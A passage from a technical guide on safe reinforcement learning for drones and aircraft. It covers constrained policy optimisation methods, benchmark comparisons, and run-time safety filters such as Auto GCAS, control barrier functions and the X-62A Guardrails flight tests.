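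### Limiting each update

In Lagrangian training, the policy breaks the limit first and the price responds afterwards. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, instead built the budget into every policy update. Their algorithm, CPO, looks for a new policy π near the current policy π_k that solves

maximise E[A(s, a)]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

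and KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) is the amount by which an action beats the current policy's usual return from that state, and A_C is the same quantity for cost. The second line therefore predicts the new policy's cost. The prediction is based on the old policy's flights, so it holds only if the two policies behave similarly. The third line keeps them similar by limiting the KL divergence, a measure of how far the action probabilities have shifted. The policies within that limit form the "trust region".

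In the two-route example, CPO would raise p in small steps and stop at 0.2. It can converge to this mixture because each update applies the budget directly, without needing a penalty weight that makes the two routes score equally.

Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how wrong the forecast can be:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, that the new policy's choice of action causes. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the second term is 140, so a policy with a budget of 25 could have a cost of 165 without contradicting the theorem. Actual errors are usually far smaller, but the theorem alone would not satisfy a safety assessor.

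The practical algorithm makes further approximations, because solving the exact problem for a large network takes too long. It treats reward and cost as linear in the network's parameters, then shortens the step until the estimated cost meets the constraint. If no policy in the trust region meets the constraint, CPO takes a recovery step, which reduces cost as fast as possible and ignores reward.

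In simulation, CPO held the cost close to the limit for most of training, while Lagrangian training often overshot or overcorrected. One task rewarded a four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but confined it to a narrower area. Lagrangian training roughly met the constraint until about the 350th iteration, when the robot learned to run and the cost spiked. Starting with a very high multiplier prevented such violations in simpler tasks but greatly reduced reward. Fixed penalties were sensitive to the choice of weight. With the same four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to massive violations, and a weight of 5 produced a robot that earned no reward.

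### When the budget is zero

A budget above zero makes more sense for motor wear than for collisions, but the usual methods work badly when the budget is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) explain in *SB-TRPO* that the multiplier can then only rise, because a policy's cost can't be negative. If the multiplier starts low, the policy stays unsafe for a long time, and if it gets too high, it can't come back down.

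With a zero budget, CPO can also learn to avoid a situation instead of learning to handle it safely. Suppose the drone earns its reward for entering a clearing where one of two possible turns hits a tree. The best policy enters and takes the other turn. Early in training, the drone sometimes takes the bad turn, so entering the clearing raises the expected cost. CPO's recovery step reduces that cost in the quickest way, which may be to stop the drone from entering. Wagner and colleagues constructed a small problem of this kind in which CPO can never learn to enter more often than it did at the start.

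Their own method, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, 75 per cent in their main experiments. The rest of the step can go towards reward. The algorithm takes a weighted average of the best step for reward and the best step for cost, with just enough weight on cost to achieve the required reduction. Setting the fraction to 100 per cent gives CPO again. Raising the fraction makes the policy safer but reduces its reward, and in their tests this trade-off was nearly linear.

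*CSPO* keeps the Lagrange multiplier but adds an immediate correction whenever the policy is over budget. Let g be the excess cost and ‖∇g‖ its steepness, meaning how quickly the cost changes as the network's parameters change. The effective multiplier is

λ + αg / ‖∇g‖²

where α sets the strength of the correction. If the cost changes slowly, the policy needs a big push to get back within the limit. If it changes quickly, the same push would overshoot, so the formula reduces it. The correction vanishes once the policy is within budget, and the problem's solutions therefore stay the same. Larger values of α restore safety sooner but temporarily lower the reward. The method depends on good estimates of the steepness, which are hard to get when unsafe events are rare.

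Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler (2026), in *SafeMPO*, also aim for gradual progress. They first compute improved action probabilities that provably move towards the safe set, without restricting them to what a particular network can represent. They then train a network to imitate the result, and any error in the imitation would weaken the guarantee. The method makes training more stable early on, when the policy has not yet learned where the limits are, and they report that it performs as well as or better than highly tuned alternatives.

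### What the theory guarantees

The Lagrangian method is exact on the two routes because the duality gap is zero. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the gap is zero whenever the rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets every constraint with some margin.

The proof describes a policy by the share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, and mixing the shares of two policies gives the shares of a third. The problem is therefore linear in the shares, and linear problems have no duality gap.

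The second condition rules out a budget of zero, since no policy can go below it. The theorem therefore does not cover hard constraints, which matter most for avoiding collisions.

Neural networks break other assumptions. Their limited ability to represent policies is probably the smallest problem. Paternain and colleagues showed that if a network can match any policy to within ε in every state, its shares of time are off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε when γ is 0.99. The larger problem is that the theory assumes the learner finds the best policy for each value of the multiplier, while network training finds only a policy that small changes cannot improve. The multiplier usually changes before training gets even that far. The costs are also estimated from a limited number of flights.

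A designer who is uncertain about the aircraft or the weather might want the constraint to hold for every wind strength in some range. This requirement can create a duality gap. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example in which the gap is zero when one transition probability is known exactly and positive when it can lie anywhere in a range. When the gap is positive, even a perfectly tuned multiplier may not lead to the best safe policy.

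Other theoretical work measures the reward lost and the constraint violations that accumulate during learning. "Regret" is the total reward lost over K episodes (training flights) compared with always using the best safe policy. In earlier algorithms, regret and total violation both grow roughly as √K. After 10,000 episodes, each total is on the order of 100 times a constant, and the average per episode shrinks towards zero as training continues. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) shows that prior knowledge can make learning much safer. If the learner is given a strictly safe policy at the start, it can avoid all violations with a probability as close to 1 as the designer likes, while its regret still grows as √K. If such a policy exists but is unknown, the total violation can still stay below a fixed bound.

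"Violation" here refers to expected cost, and some definitions also let safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. Under those definitions, the two-route learner that goes fast every fifth round has a total violation of about zero. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) uses a stricter count that doesn't allow cancellation, so that learner's total keeps growing by 0.8 every five rounds. With the paper's algorithm, the share of episodes with more than a small violation shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can keep every episode safe without further assumptions, because a learner that knows nothing about an action has to try it at least once to learn whether it is safe.

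### Learning when a simulator is not enough

Some effects are hard to simulate, such as the airflow close to a ship's deck or the wear of a particular airframe, and learning about them requires flying the real aircraft. Those flights need a safe starting point. A safety filter can also block dangerous commands while the policy learns.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with an approximate model of the machine, a limit on the model's error, and at least one policy that is safe for every machine consistent with both. The algorithm draws many possible versions of the machine's dynamics. Before each episode, it chooses the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that stay within a slightly reduced safety budget in every version. The episode must also be informative, meaning that it passes through states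 where the model is still uncertain. The new data narrow the range of possible dynamics, so more policies qualify as safe. Learning ends when no safe policy would be informative enough.

Under the paper's assumptions, every episode's policy keeps its expected cost within the budget with high probability, though individual episodes can still exceed it. The reduction in the budget grows with the square of the episode's length, so for a flight ten times as long, the drawn versions would have to match the real machine a hundred times more closely to keep the same margin.

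The learner can reach a policy only through a continuous series of safe policies from its starting point. For example, a drone that has to keep a fixed speed and height might start with a policy that passes a tree on the left. Passing on the right might be faster and equally safe, but every policy in between would fly the drone into the tree. The learner will never find that route unless someone supplies a starting policy that passes on the right.

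*Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Anytime Safety Guarantees via Robust Safe Gradient Flow* (Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés, 2025) presents an algorithm that does not need a model of the machine. At each update, the algorithm looks for the change in the network's parameters that is closest to the best one for reward, subject to a limit on how fast the cost may approach its budget. The paper calculates how many episodes the algorithm needs to move from one safe policy to another with a chosen probability. The algorithm can reuse data from earlier policies, so it needs fewer new flights. It finds solutions that small changes cannot improve, but these may not be the best overall, and it was tested only on a simulated navigation task and on balancing a pole on a cart.

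Recorded flights also provide data without new risk, but they contain only the manoeuvres that earlier pilots or controllers chose. The learner has to extrapolate to estimate the reward and cost of any other manoeuvre. Because training favours manoeuvres with high estimated reward and low estimated cost, it tends to select those whose reward is overestimated or whose cost is underestimated. A common precaution is to keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour, which limits how much the policy can improve on it.

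Vignola and colleagues trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around a stack of tyres. They trained an initial policy on recorded drives, then let the car continue to learn carefully on the track, making 60 decisions a second. The constraint limited the kinetic energy lost in collisions. The car improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit throughout, while a version that relied on the average of its estimates of this loss lost more energy. This is encouraging evidence from real hardware, but it comes from three training runs. The car also used a group of neural networks in place of the statistical model in the proof, so the formal guarantee does not apply to it.

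A learned world model replaces the simulator. A network learns to predict the next sensor readings, reward and cost, and the policy trains on the flights the network predicts. SafeDreamer, which Huang and colleagues published in 2024, is a well-known example. Such methods need fewer real flights, but Vignola and colleagues count SafeDreamer among the methods that ensure safety only after training has converged. If the recorded flights contain few collisions, the world model may also predict that a dangerous gap is clear, and the policy will train on that error.

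### What the benchmarks show

Most of the evidence on these methods comes from one family of simulated tasks, which began with Safety Gym, released by OpenAI in 2019. A simple robot moves around an open floor for 1,000 steps, earning reward for reaching goals and incurring a cost for touching hazards. The robots range from a single point to a four-legged walker. Stooke and colleagues report that simple Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better in the original comparison. Safety Gym's maintained successor, Safety-Gymnasium, was released in 2023 and adds tasks in which the robot must stay under a speed limit.

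Wagner and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, all with a budget of zero. They trained each method for 20 million steps with each of five random seeds, which fix the network's initial parameters and the chance events in training. They measured success by the share of episodes with no violation. They also reported a "safe reward", the average reward when every episode with a violation counts as zero. The table gives results for a navigation task and a speed-limit task, with the standard deviation between seeds.

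| Method | Violation-free episodes, Point Goal | Safe reward, Point Goal | Violation-free episodes, Hopper Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 68% ± 7 | 1.6 | 100% ± 0 |
| Lagrangian, with proximal policy optimisation | 47% ± 13 | 1.3 | 58% ± 44 |
| Lagrangian, with a trust region | 79% ± 6 | 0.09 | 60% ± 50 |
| PID Lagrangian | 81% ± 7 | −1.8 | 84% ± 16 |
| CPO | 86% ± 5 | −1.3 | 100% ± 0 |

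On the four hardest tasks, which involved reaching goals or pushing objects, SB-TRPO broke the constraint in 21 to 34 per cent of episodes. The lowest rate for any method on any of these tasks was 7 per cent, achieved by CPO, which earned a negative reward on that task. Robots with high safety scores had often learned to do very little. The comparison favours SB-TRPO somewhat, since several of the other methods were designed for budgets above zero. However, allowing the others a budget of 15 made them less safe, and it barely raised their reward on the easier tasks.

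The spread between seeds matters as much as the average. If three of five policies were always safe and the other two never were, the result would be about 60 ± 50 per cent, and the average would describe none of them. An engineer can train several policies and keep the best, but should then test it on fresh episodes, because its score is partly due to luck.

*CSPO*, a second recent comparison, reports results for twelve methods on nine tasks, with five seeds and a cost budget of 25. Its own method kept the average cost within the budget on all nine tasks. The plain and PID Lagrangian methods each exceeded it on four, mostly by less than 2, and one penalty-based method exceeded it on eight. The PID method also earned far less reward in the two goal-reaching tasks, for example 6.2 points against 27.1 with a car-like robot. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the best and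 worst quarters of the results. That is sensible for comparing algorithms but unhelpful for judging safety, because the worst quarter matters most there.

A low average cost can also hide very bad episodes. In a Safety Gym task with a car-like robot, Sootla and colleagues measured an average cost of 1.0 for a method that limited conditional value at risk. At least 90 per cent of episodes had no cost, but one in a hundred had a cost of 39 or more. With the PID method, the average was 13.7, and one in a hundred episodes had a cost of 83 or more. The method that tracked the remaining budget averaged 0.2, and at least 99 per cent of its episodes had no cost. It earned about 5 per cent less reward than training with no constraint.

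These tasks leave out much of what makes flight dangerous. A robot that touches a hazard can often carry on, whereas a drone that hits a branch usually falls. If each step in a hazard counts as 1 toward a limit of 25, the robot can spend 25 steps of every episode there. Each robot moves alone and is trained and tested in the same simulator, with no change in weather, payload or sensor quality. The benchmarks can show that a training method is poor, but a good score is weak evidence that a particular aircraft is safe. Wagner and colleagues recommend pairing their method with safeguards during operation.

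### Choosing a method and reading its training curves

Engineers can spot many failures during training by plotting the reward, the cost and the multiplier separately for every seed, along with the share of violation-free episodes. *CSPO* adds two useful measures: how often the average cost exceeds the limit after the first 30 per cent of training, and how long each excess lasts.

| Method | When to use it | How it fails | What the training curves show |
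|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Lagrangian | A good simulator, a budget above zero, and a need for a simple first attempt | Oscillates around the limit, so the final policy depends on when training stops | Cost and multiplier rise and fall in waves, with the multiplier peaking about a quarter of a cycle after the cost |
| PID Lagrangian | The plain method oscillates and there is time for tuning | Strong settings make the multiplier swing and suppress learning | Cost stays near the limit, the multiplier jumps between extremes and reward stays low |
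| CPO | Cost must stay near the limit throughout training | Spends long periods in recovery, especially at a budget of zero | Cost falls while reward stays flat or goes negative |
| SB-TRPO | Any violation is unacceptable, but the policy must still do the task | Leaves some violations on hard tasks | Reward keeps rising while the share of violation-free episodes levels off below 100% |
| CSPO | The policy takes too long to return within the limit | Corrects badly when unsafe events are rare and cost estimates are noisy | Isolated spikes in cost that do not get shorter |
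| Safe exploration from a known safe policy | Learning has to continue on the real machine | Stays near its starting point, or relies on a wrong model | Reward levels off early, or measured cost exceeds predicted cost |
| Recorded data or a world model | Real flights are scarce and expensive | Exploits errors where data are thin | Predicted cost stays within the budget while cost in real tests does not |

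## Guarding the trained policy while it operates

Training under a constraint reduces violations but rarely eliminates them, so engineers often put a safety filter between the policy and the motors. Before the vehicle carries out each command, the filter predicts the result and changes the command if that result would be unsafe. Run-time assurance means letting an unverified controller operate under a simpler, trusted filter of this kind.

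Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat the filter as a function that takes the vehicle's state and the main controller's requested command and returns the command sent to the vehicle. The returned command has to keep the vehicle safe and should otherwise stay as close as possible to the request. The filter works the same way whether the main controller is a neural network, a conventional autopilot or a human pilot.

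Run-time assurance reduces what engineers have to prove. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" only if its probability is about one in a billion per flight hour, and no practical amount of test flying could show that for a neural network. The proof has to cover only the filter, so it does not get harder as the network grows, and engineers do not have to repeat it after retraining. Hobbs and colleagues still want some independent confidence in the main controller, because they intend the filter as an extra layer of protection.

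### States from which the vehicle can recover

A filter that blocked only forbidden states would act too late. Suppose the drone in the wood is flying at 10 metres per second towards a trunk and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, but cannot swerve. It needs v²/(2a), or 10 metres, to stop. At 8 metres from the trunk it has not hit anything, so its state is permitted, but a collision is already certain.

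The safe set contains only the states from which a safe return is still possible without breaking a rule on the way. For this drone, these are the states where the distance to the trunk is at least v²/2a. The safe set is smaller than the set of permitted states because brakes, motors and wings have limited strength and take time to act. Hobbs and colleagues describe a wingman who must stay at least 30 metres from the lead aircraft. The wingman can be slightly more than 30 metres away and still be closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time.

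The safe set also depends on which recovery manoeuvres the designer counts. A drone that can swerve as well as brake can safely fly closer to the trunk. Counting only one fixed manoeuvre shrinks the set and restricts the policy more, but engineers then have to verify only that manoeuvre.

### Switching to a backup controller

The simplest filter switches between the policy and a backup controller, which is a fixed, trusted manoeuvre. A quadrotor can brake and hover. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air, so its backup might be a level circle in clear airspace. At each control step, the filter does the following:

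1. It predicts the state one step ahead if the policy's command goes through.
2. It simulates the backup manoeuvre from that state.
3. It checks that the simulated path breaks no rule and ends in a condition that the backup controller can maintain indefinitely, such as a hover away from obstacles.
4. If the path passes, the vehicle carries out the policy's command. Otherwise, the backup manoeuvre starts immediately.

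The filter passes a command only if the vehicle will still have an escape maneuver afterwards. If the next command fails the check, the vehicle can fly the escape that the filter found one step earlier. A vehicle that starts with an escape therefore always has one, whatever the policy commands, as long as it moves as the model predicts.

Engineers can instead compute a safe set before the flight, so the filter only has to check whether the predicted state is inside it. This requires less computing in flight, but Hobbs and colleagues explain that for complex vehicles the calculation may be impossible or may give a set much smaller than necessary. Simulating the backup in flight works better for complex vehicles and changing surroundings. However, the prediction is less accurate for longer manoeuvres, and a simulation that checks only separate instants can miss a brief violation between them.

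The designer also has to decide when the policy gets control back. A "latched" filter keeps the backup controller in control until the system meets a set condition, such as ten seconds of level flight. An "unlatched" filter returns control as soon as the state is safe again, which interrupts the task less but can cause the system to switch rapidly between controllers at the edge of the safe set.

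### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a backup switch that has protected human pilots since 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), Lockheed Martin and NASA developed it to prevent pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. The system locates the aircraft by GPS and compares its predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot.

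Hobbs and colleagues describe a rescue in May 2016. A student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g over Arizona, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, called three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the third call, and the aircraft levelled out less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

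Wetsig's official AFRL account, *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, credits the system with saving 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, most recently in July 2020. Cremedas (2022), in *Software Saves Lives*, gives a count of 11 F-16s by November 2022 and reports that the Air Force Safety Center's chief of aviation safety said 15 people were alive because of the system. Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, lists 12 F-16s and 13 pilots on its undated page *Auto GCAS*. These totals depend partly on judgement. Cremedas reports that the Safety Center counts all three F-22 activations between 2016 and 2021 as saves, while Lockheed Martin's developers considered only one definite.

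This is strong evidence that a filter can work for years in ordinary service. But a count of rescues omits both unnecessary activations and crashes the system failed to prevent, so it does not give a failure rate. Auto GCAS also has a relatively easy task, because it guards a well-understood aircraft against terrain that does not move.

Auto GCAS acts at the last instant because an earlier recovery would interfere with deliberate low flying. Popular Science reports that it engaged at about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground when two pilots passed out over Nevada within about six months. An Air Force engineer told Cremedas that pilots at first disliked having a computer fly their aircraft, but that many now ask when they will get the system. The US Navy will also start fitting it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, according to Aviation Week.

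### Shields

A shield works well for safety rules about the order and timing of actions. The engineer writes a formal model of the vehicle and expresses the rule in temporal logic. Software then works out which actions in each state leave the vehicle able to obey the rule from then on, and the shield blocks all others. Suppose a drone must be heading home within 30 seconds of losing its radio link, and turning round takes up to 8 seconds. The shield allows any action for the first 22 seconds and then only the turn for home.

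A shield can also come from a general proof about the vehicle's motion. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain this with a train that must stop before a point e on the track. At each decision, the train may accelerate at rate A or brake at rate B, and the next decision comes at most T seconds later. The shield allows acceleration only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/2B ≤ e

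where x is the train's position and v its speed. The second and third terms give the distance it covers while accelerating, and the fourth gives its braking distance from the new, higher speed. With v at 20 metres per second, A and B at 1 metre per second squared and T at 1 second, the train needs 241 metres to accelerate and then stop, but only 200 metres if it brakes at once. Between those two distances, the shield blocks acceleration although the train is not yet in danger. A computer-checked proof covers every speed and position, so nobody has to store a table of them.

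Shields computed in advance are fast in operation, but they need a complete model from the start. Feng and colleagues note that methods that analyse each action during operation can use an updated model, though most guarantee safety only for a limited time ahead.

### Control barrier functions

A backup switch replaces the policy's command completely, even when a slight change would be enough. A filter based on a control barrier function makes the smallest change that keeps the vehicle safe. The function, h, is non-negative in the safe region and falls to zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

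Molnar, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions*, write the filter as an optimisation problem:

minimise (u − u_d)ᵀ Γ (u − u_d)

subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

Here u_d is the command that the main controller requests and u is the command that the vehicle receives. The matrix Γ puts different kinds of command, such as acceleration and roll rate, on a comparable scale. The function α increases with h and is zero when h is zero, so the constraint does not allow h to decrease at the edge of the safe region. For most vehicle models the constraint is linear in u, and the quantity to minimise is quadratic in u, so the problem is a quadratic program. Computers solve such problems very quickly, and with only one constraint there is an explicit formula for the answer.

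Suppose a drone's command is its speed v towards a wall, h is its distance from the wall, and α(h) is 0.5h. Since h falls at rate v, the constraint becomes v ≤ 0.5h. At 10 metres from the wall, the filter reduces a request for 8 metres per second to 5 and passes a request for 4 unchanged. The limit falls as the drone gets closer, reaching 1 metre per second at 2 metres, so the drone slows smoothly and never reaches the wall.

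Real drones and aircraft cannot change speed instantly. If the command is an acceleration, it does not affect the rate at which h is falling at that instant, so the constraint has nothing to adjust. A common remedy is to use a second barrier function,

hₑ = dh/dt + α(h)

which in this example is 0.5h − v. Applying the same rule to hₑ limits the acceleration towards the wall to 0.25h − v. At 20 metres from the wall and 8 metres per second, the limit is −3, so the drone has to brake at 3 metres per second squared or more.

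The guarantee fails if the filter commands more than the vehicle can deliver. At 60 metres from the wall and 30 metres per second, hₑ is zero, so the drone still counts as safe, but the filter commands braking at 15 metres per second squared. A drone that can manage only 5 needs 90 metres to stop and will hit the wall. Molnar and colleagues' basic filter does not limit its commands, and they point out that capping its output or relaxing the safety condition would remove the formal guarantee. They instead tuned the filter so that its commands stayed reasonable in simulation.

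The choice of barrier function also affects which controls the filter uses. An aeroplane has to roll before it can turn, so with a poorly chosen function the filter may slow or pitch the aircraft without banking it away from danger. Molnar and colleagues constructed functions that let the filter use all the controls, and their simulated aircraft avoided another aircraft and two geofence boundaries at once.

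### Predictive filters and reachability

A barrier function filter responds to the current state without planning a path, and a backup switch checks only one path. If the backup manoeuvre is to brake in a straight line, the switch may stop a drone in front of a tree that it could have flown round. A predictive filter searches for an escape path. At each step, it looks for a sequence of future commands that keeps the vehicle within its limits and ends in a state where it can remain safe. It chooses the sequence whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's command. The vehicle carries out that first command, and the filter then plans again.

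If the filter finds no new plan in time, the vehicle can continue with the old one, which already ends safely. Predictive filters usually allow the policy more freedom than a fixed backup does, but they must solve a larger optimisation problem many times a second. The planning problem may also have several local solutions, and an escape may exist even if the solver finds none.

Reachability analysis calculates the safe set directly by working backwards from failure. It starts with the forbidden states and adds every state from which all available commands lead to a forbidden state within one time step. It then repeats this step with the enlarged set until there are no more states to add. The remaining states form the largest possible safe set.

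In a simplified example, a drone flies towards a wall. Each second, it can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second, and it then moves at the new speed for that second. If it is 1 metre from the wall at a speed of 3, it slows to 2 and hits the wall, so the first pass marks this state as unsafe. If it is 4 metres away at a speed of 4, it can slow only to 3, which brings it to the state just marked. The second pass therefore marks this state too, although the collision is two seconds away.

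Engineers can account for wind or an opponent's movements by assuming the worst disturbance at each step. The safe set is then the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0, where V(x) is the smallest margin the vehicle will ever have if it responds as well as possible to the worst disturbances. This is the most thorough of these methods, but the computation it requires rises steeply with the number of state variables. Engineers can also run the analysis forwards to find every state the vehicle might reach given the uncertainty, and check that all of them are permitted.

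### Flying a filter on the X-62A

In September 2024, a filter based on control barrier functions flew on the X-62A, an F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for flight research. The filter guarded a human pilot in these flights, not a learned policy, though learned agents have flown the same aircraft in other tests. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report 14 test points in five flights with the Air Force Test Pilot School. They believe this was the first use of a control barrier function on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft. The pilots were told to try to break the limits.

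The filter, called Guardrails, does not solve a quadratic program. That would have required calculating how the whole predicted path changes with each state variable, which takes too long for an aircraft model. Guardrails instead simulates a backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees, and finds the smallest safety margin along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

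command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

The weight λ is exp(−βh) while the margin h is positive, and 1 once h reaches zero. The constant β determines how close to the limit the filter starts to take over. At zero margin, the aircraft flies the backup manoeuvre. According to the model, the margin cannot fall further during that manoeuvre.

For illustration, let h be in metres and β be 0.02, so that λ = exp(−0.02h). The pilot pushes the nose down, requesting 0.2 g, while the backup manoeuvre calls for 2 g. These numbers are not from the flight tests. Singletary and colleagues do not give a value for β, and they measured the geofence margin as a scaled time to collision instead of a distance.

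| Smallest margin on the backup path | Weight on the backup command | Load factor commanded |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 0.02 | 0.23 g |
| 100 m | 0.14 | 0.44 g |
| 50 m | 0.37 | 0.86 g |
| 20 m | 0.67 | 1.41 g |
| 0 m | 1.00 | 2.00 g |

With the wings nearly level, a load factor below about 1 g curves the flight path downwards and a higher one curves it upwards. The aircraft in this example therefore starts to pull out when the margin is about 41 metres. The margin is the height to spare above the floor on the predicted recovery, not the aircraft's current height above it, so an aircraft in a steep dive can be hundreds of metres up and have a margin of only 20 metres.

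In the first flight test, the load factor had to stay between 0.2 and 4 g. The filter limited the command to that range without using the blending rule. When the pilot pulled hard on the stick, the measured load factor exceeded the limit by fractions of a g, because the aircraft's response was more complicated than the simple delay in the model. Singletary and colleagues suggest using a wider margin or a more detailed model.

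The altitude test set a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700. The pilot started just below 21,000 feet, tried to climb through the ceiling and then to dive through the floor. The aircraft stayed within both limits. The weight λ never reached 1, so the pilot always kept some control. λ fell quickly when the pilot turned away from a limit.

In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the boundary. After about 25 seconds, the filter's commands began to differ markedly from the pilot's, and the aircraft banked until it was flying parallel to the fence. The pilot then tried for about 25 seconds to roll towards the fence, but the filter had almost complete control and kept the aircraft parallel.

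Later tests combined the limits. In one, the pilot approached the fence and the floor together with the nose about five degrees down, and the filter banked the aircraft to about 60 degrees while raising the nose. In another, with all three kinds of limit active, the filter held the aircraft along the fence at a bank of 75 degrees and gave control back when the pilot turned away. The pilot then rolled the other way and flew at the fence again while descending. At the floor, the pilot pulled back hard, and the filter allowed the climb but capped its command at 4 g. In a ten-minute test of repeated attempts to breach the limits, the aircraft never crossed the fence or the floor.

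When the pilot kept pushing toward an altitude limit, the aircraft bounced gently up and down. The filter pushed back harder as the margin shrank, which restored the margin and returned authority to the pilot, who pushed again. Giving the filter more control would reduce the bouncing, but the team wanted to leave the pilot as much control as possible. The filter also intervened further from the floor than necessary. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly because the filter did not control airspeed or limit pitch or angle of attack. The filter did not guard against collisions with other aircraft.

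Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points, although the measured load factor briefly left its range. The results show that the method can work on a fast jet against a determined pilot, but they are weaker evidence of how often it would fail. Even if the test points had been a random sample of service conditions, 14 successes would be compatible, at the 95 per cent level, with a failure rate as high as about 19 per cent. Singletary heads a company that develops such filters, so independent tests would be valuable.

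The same filter would, in theory, protect an aircraft from a learned policy, because the proof makes almost no assumptions about the requested commands. But a policy may push against a limit for longer than a person would, or change its commands much faster than the aircraft can respond. Flights with human pilots provide little evidence about either problem.

### Training with the filter in place

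If a policy will fly under a filter, engineers have to decide whether to train it under one. A policy trained without the filter faces a form of distribution shift in service, because the vehicle will sometimes do something other than what the policy commanded. Training with the filter prevents unsafe exploration, which matters when training on a real machine. But then training never exposes the policy to the consequences of its bad commands, and it may come to depend on the filter to correct them.

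*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of training under a filter that replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one. The first, safeguarding the environment, treats the filter as part of the outside world, so the algorithm learns only from the command it requested and the resulting reward. The second, safeguarding the policy, makes the filter the last layer of the network, so the algorithm can calculate how changing the requested command would change the corrected one. Under mild assumptions, the best achievable return is the same in both cases, but learning can proceed very differently.

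Both methods suffer from "action aliasing". Suppose the filter caps a drone's speed at 5 metres per second. Requests for 6 and 12 both result in 5 and earn the same reward, so the rewards don't steer the learner towards the request that is nearly safe. In a small demonstration, Markgraf and colleagues safeguarded the environment and updated a policy 50 times. Its requests never entered the safe range, and even the corrected actions were not the best available. Without a filter, the same procedure found the best action, which happened to be safe.

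The team then trained policies in simulation to balance a pendulum, stabilise a quadrotor, steer round obstacles and manage a building's energy use, with seven training runs for each method. The two methods were equivalent for algorithms whose policies choose actions at random and whose critics estimate only the value of each state. For policies without randomness, safeguarding the environment worked clearly better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs that safeguarded the policy failed to learn properly because the calculation through the filter did not show how to move an unsafe request towards the safe range.

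A penalty proportional to the square of the filter's correction usually solved this problem. In the speed example, the penalty for requesting 12 is then 49 times the penalty for requesting 6, so training can favour the better request. With such a penalty, or a similar term in the policy's training objective, safeguarding the policy matched or beat safeguarding the environment in the tests without randomness, but took 3 to 12 times as much computation. However, the penalty slightly worsened the results of the randomised policies on the obstacle task, and a large penalty could harm learning on the pendulum. Safeguarding the environment with a moderate penalty therefore seems a sensible first choice.

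A filter can also improve the policy that training produces. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained simulated controllers to choose both a command and how long to hold it. The filter switched to a backup controller whenever a one-step prediction crossed a safety threshold, and the learner lost 100 points for each intervention. Controllers trained without the filter had to issue commands 1.27 to 1.84 times as often and kept the vehicles less steady. A Lagrangian method with the same safety condition had violation rates of up to 35 per cent.

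Haroon and colleagues also recorded how often the filter intervened after training. It never intervened with one learning algorithm, and with another it intervened on 0.04 per cent of steps when balancing a pole on a cart. So these policies had learned to stay within the limits largely by themselves. But when the reward for holding commands longer was too large, some policies kept exceeding the threshold and the filter intervened constantly. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that trained the drone in the wood, either learned to issue commands as often as possible or repeatedly triggered the filter.

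An assessor should therefore ask how often the filter intervenes and how the policy performs in simulation with the filter off. A policy that crashes immediately without the filter provides no second layer of protection if the filter fails. The intervention rate is also worth recording in service, because a rise may be an early sign that conditions have changed.

### What a filter cannot guarantee

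Every guarantee depends on an accurate model of the vehicle. If the drone's filter is designed for braking at 5 metres per second squared, it will let the drone fly at 10 metres per second until it is 10 metres from a trunk. If a heavy payload reduces the braking to 4 metres per second squared, the drone will still be moving at about 4.5 metres per second when it hits the trunk. Engineers can assume weaker brakes and stronger wind than they expect, but each margin shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene more often.

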